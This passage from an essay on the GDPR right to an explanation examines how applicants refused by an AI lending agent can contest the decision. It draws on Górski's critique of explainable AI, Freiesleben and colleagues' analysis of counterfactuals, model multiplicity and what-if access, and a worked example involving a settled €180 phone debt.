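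The survey predates both the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment and AI lending agents, so controllers may now provide more information. Hamburg's 2025 fine over unexplained credit card refusals suggests that at least some still don't.

### Whether technical explanations help people object

The Court of Justice treats the explanation as a means of contesting the decision, and *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that policy documents commonly describe it this way too. Several recent works cast doubt on whether the explanations organisations can produce help people contest decisions.

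*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning formal compliance with no real effect. In its example of credit scoring, a refused borrower can't do anything with the weights of the factors, or with being told only that the lender used AI.

Górski relies on an old distinction between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to report which neurons fired during the deliberations. A judge who follows an expert witness also can't simply say that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks a lender shouldn't be able to simply say that its scoring system decided an application.

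By this standard the corrected letter is incomplete. It says the agent very probably refused the applicant because of a settled €180 debt, but not what allows the lender to count a settled debt against her. The missing sentence might be "Our lending policy allows us to refuse anyone who has had an overdue debt in the past six years, even if they have paid it." If the policy contains no such rule, the lender can't honestly write that sentence, and it has learned that its policy doesn't support the refusal.

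A justification can also hide the real reason. "Your contract ends before the last repayment is due" is a valid ground for refusing a loan, and it already appears in the agent's notes. If the lender's lawyers wrote the letter without looking at the reruns, they would probably choose this ground and give a convincing but wrong explanation. An employee could reconsider the application and refuse it because of the contract, but that would be a new decision with its own reasons. Górski wants a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation, so under his proposal the lender would still have to find out what decided the case.

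*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal reasoning and machine reasoning are too different. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the research meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Part of the difficulty may be that legal requirements vary. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) examined several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, and concluded that each needs explanations with different properties.

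### Why a counterfactual doesn't prove a mistake

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the criticism most precisely in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They distinguish a borrower who accepts a refusal and wants to know what to change before applying again from one who thinks the refusal was a mistake and wants to overturn it. They argue that researchers have concentrated on helping the first and neglected the second.

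They judge mistakes by the lender's own standard. Suppose the lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold $\tau$. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability for people with the facts $x$. The lender has only an estimate, $\hat p$, and a record of the facts, $\tilde x$, which may contain errors. It should approve the loan if $p(x)>\tau$ but actually approves it if $\hat p(\tilde x)>\tau$. A refusal is a mistake if

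$$p(x)>\tau \quad\text{but}\quad \hat p(\tilde x)\le\tau$$

If the applicant learns that the agent usually refuses her with the phone debt on file and usually approves her without it, she might argue that a settled €180 debt shouldn't change the decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong. The wrong one could be the approval, so she hasn't shown that the agent made a mistake in her case.

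Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other common methods. LIME fits a simple model around a person's case to estimate which way each fact pushes the result, and Anchors looks for a set of facts sufficient to keep the decision the same. If LIME indicated that asking for a larger loan would improve someone's chances, that would be strange and suggest an error in the decision model, but the person's own refusal could still be correct.

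### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that are strong enough, one of which is wrong data. If the phone debt belonged to someone else with the same name, and the system approved the application once the lender removed the debt, the lender would have to concede or doubt its own system. To find this out, the applicant needs to know which facts the lender used and have "what-if access", which lets her get the system's decision on alternative facts she chooses.

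Another is disagreement between equally good models. A lender that trains a scoring model makes many arbitrary choices along the way, and different choices would have produced different models that predict just as well overall. If 30 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse, then at least 30 are wrong about that person, whichever decision is right. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong:

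$$P(\text{wrong}) \ge \min(0.30,\ 0.70) = 0.30$$

The 20 reruns of the lending agent can't replace this test because they all use the same model and could all repeat the same mistake. The 19 refusals show that the agent is consistent, but they don't show that it is correct.

The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the system never considered. If software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could submit earlier drafts. Our applicant's file is accurate, so new evidence is probably her best option, and this option depends heavily on a true explanation. After reading the first draft of the letter, she would have asked her employer to confirm that it would renew her contract. That might have achieved nothing, because the agent refused her 17 times out of 20 even with a permanent contract. After reading the corrected letter, she could send proof that the phone company had billed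 her by mistake or that she had paid her rent on time for five years.

Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that meeting these demands could be expensive for lenders and might expose trade secrets. But they question whether a decision-maker should automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it.

They deliberately concentrate on whether the lender predicted repayment correctly and set aside whether its standards are fair. Counterfactuals do support an objection to those standards. Our applicant could say that a lender shouldn't hold a small, settled debt against anybody, even if people with such debts default slightly more often. To make that objection, she needs to know that the debt decided the outcome, and the reruns are good evidence that it did.

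### The case for a short, checkable account

A person can object to a decision without first proving that it was wrong. The GDPR lets our applicant give her side and ask for a person to look at the case, and she can do both without understanding the agent. One lawyer questioned by State and colleagues said that customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation", because the SHAP chart at least shows them where to inquire further.

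On this view, the lender could fit everything she needs into a few lines:

> We used your income (€2,900 net a month), your employment contract (ends 30 April 2027) and your credit file (a phone debt of €180 from 2021, paid). Our agent would probably have approved the loan without the debt, but it would probably still have refused if you had a permanent contract.

She can check every fact in the first sentence against her own papers and learn from the other two what to dispute. A longer letter would add detail but might be harder to understand, a familiar trade-off that State and colleagues also found.

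Freiesleben and colleagues support part of this case. They want people to know which data the lender used and to see what the system would decide if the facts were different. The main difference is that in the short account the lender picks the alternatives, and it could leave out one that would embarrass it. With what-if access, the applicant picks them and could ask about a smaller loan or a different nationality. Answering each question reliably would take perhaps 20 runs of the agent, so a lender would probably limit how many questions an applicant could ask.

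How much the account should include depends on whether it only helps the applicant decide whether to object or also has to support the review that follows. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) describes explanation as something that enables people to contest decisions, but leaves open whether the explanation that helps someone decide to object is enough for the review. The short account is probably enough for the applicant to start an objection, but she may need the lender's policy on settled debts, the agent's notes and the rerun results to win it. The person reviewing her case certainly needs all three.

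The short account is also harder to check than it looks. The applicant can confirm that the debt was €180, but not that the agent would have approved her without it. Letting her test what-if cases wouldn't fully solve this, because she would still have to trust the results the lender reported.

Some remedies don't require the recipient to understand anything. Besides explanation, *Two Means to an End Goal* lists control over the input data, requests for a new decision and audits as ways to challenge an algorithm. One lawyer interviewed by State and colleagues cared mainly about whether there was an efficient procedure, however hard the rules were to understand. A one-line objection could be enough if the employee who handles it has the authority to approve loans and sees that the agent refused the applicant over €180 she had already paid.
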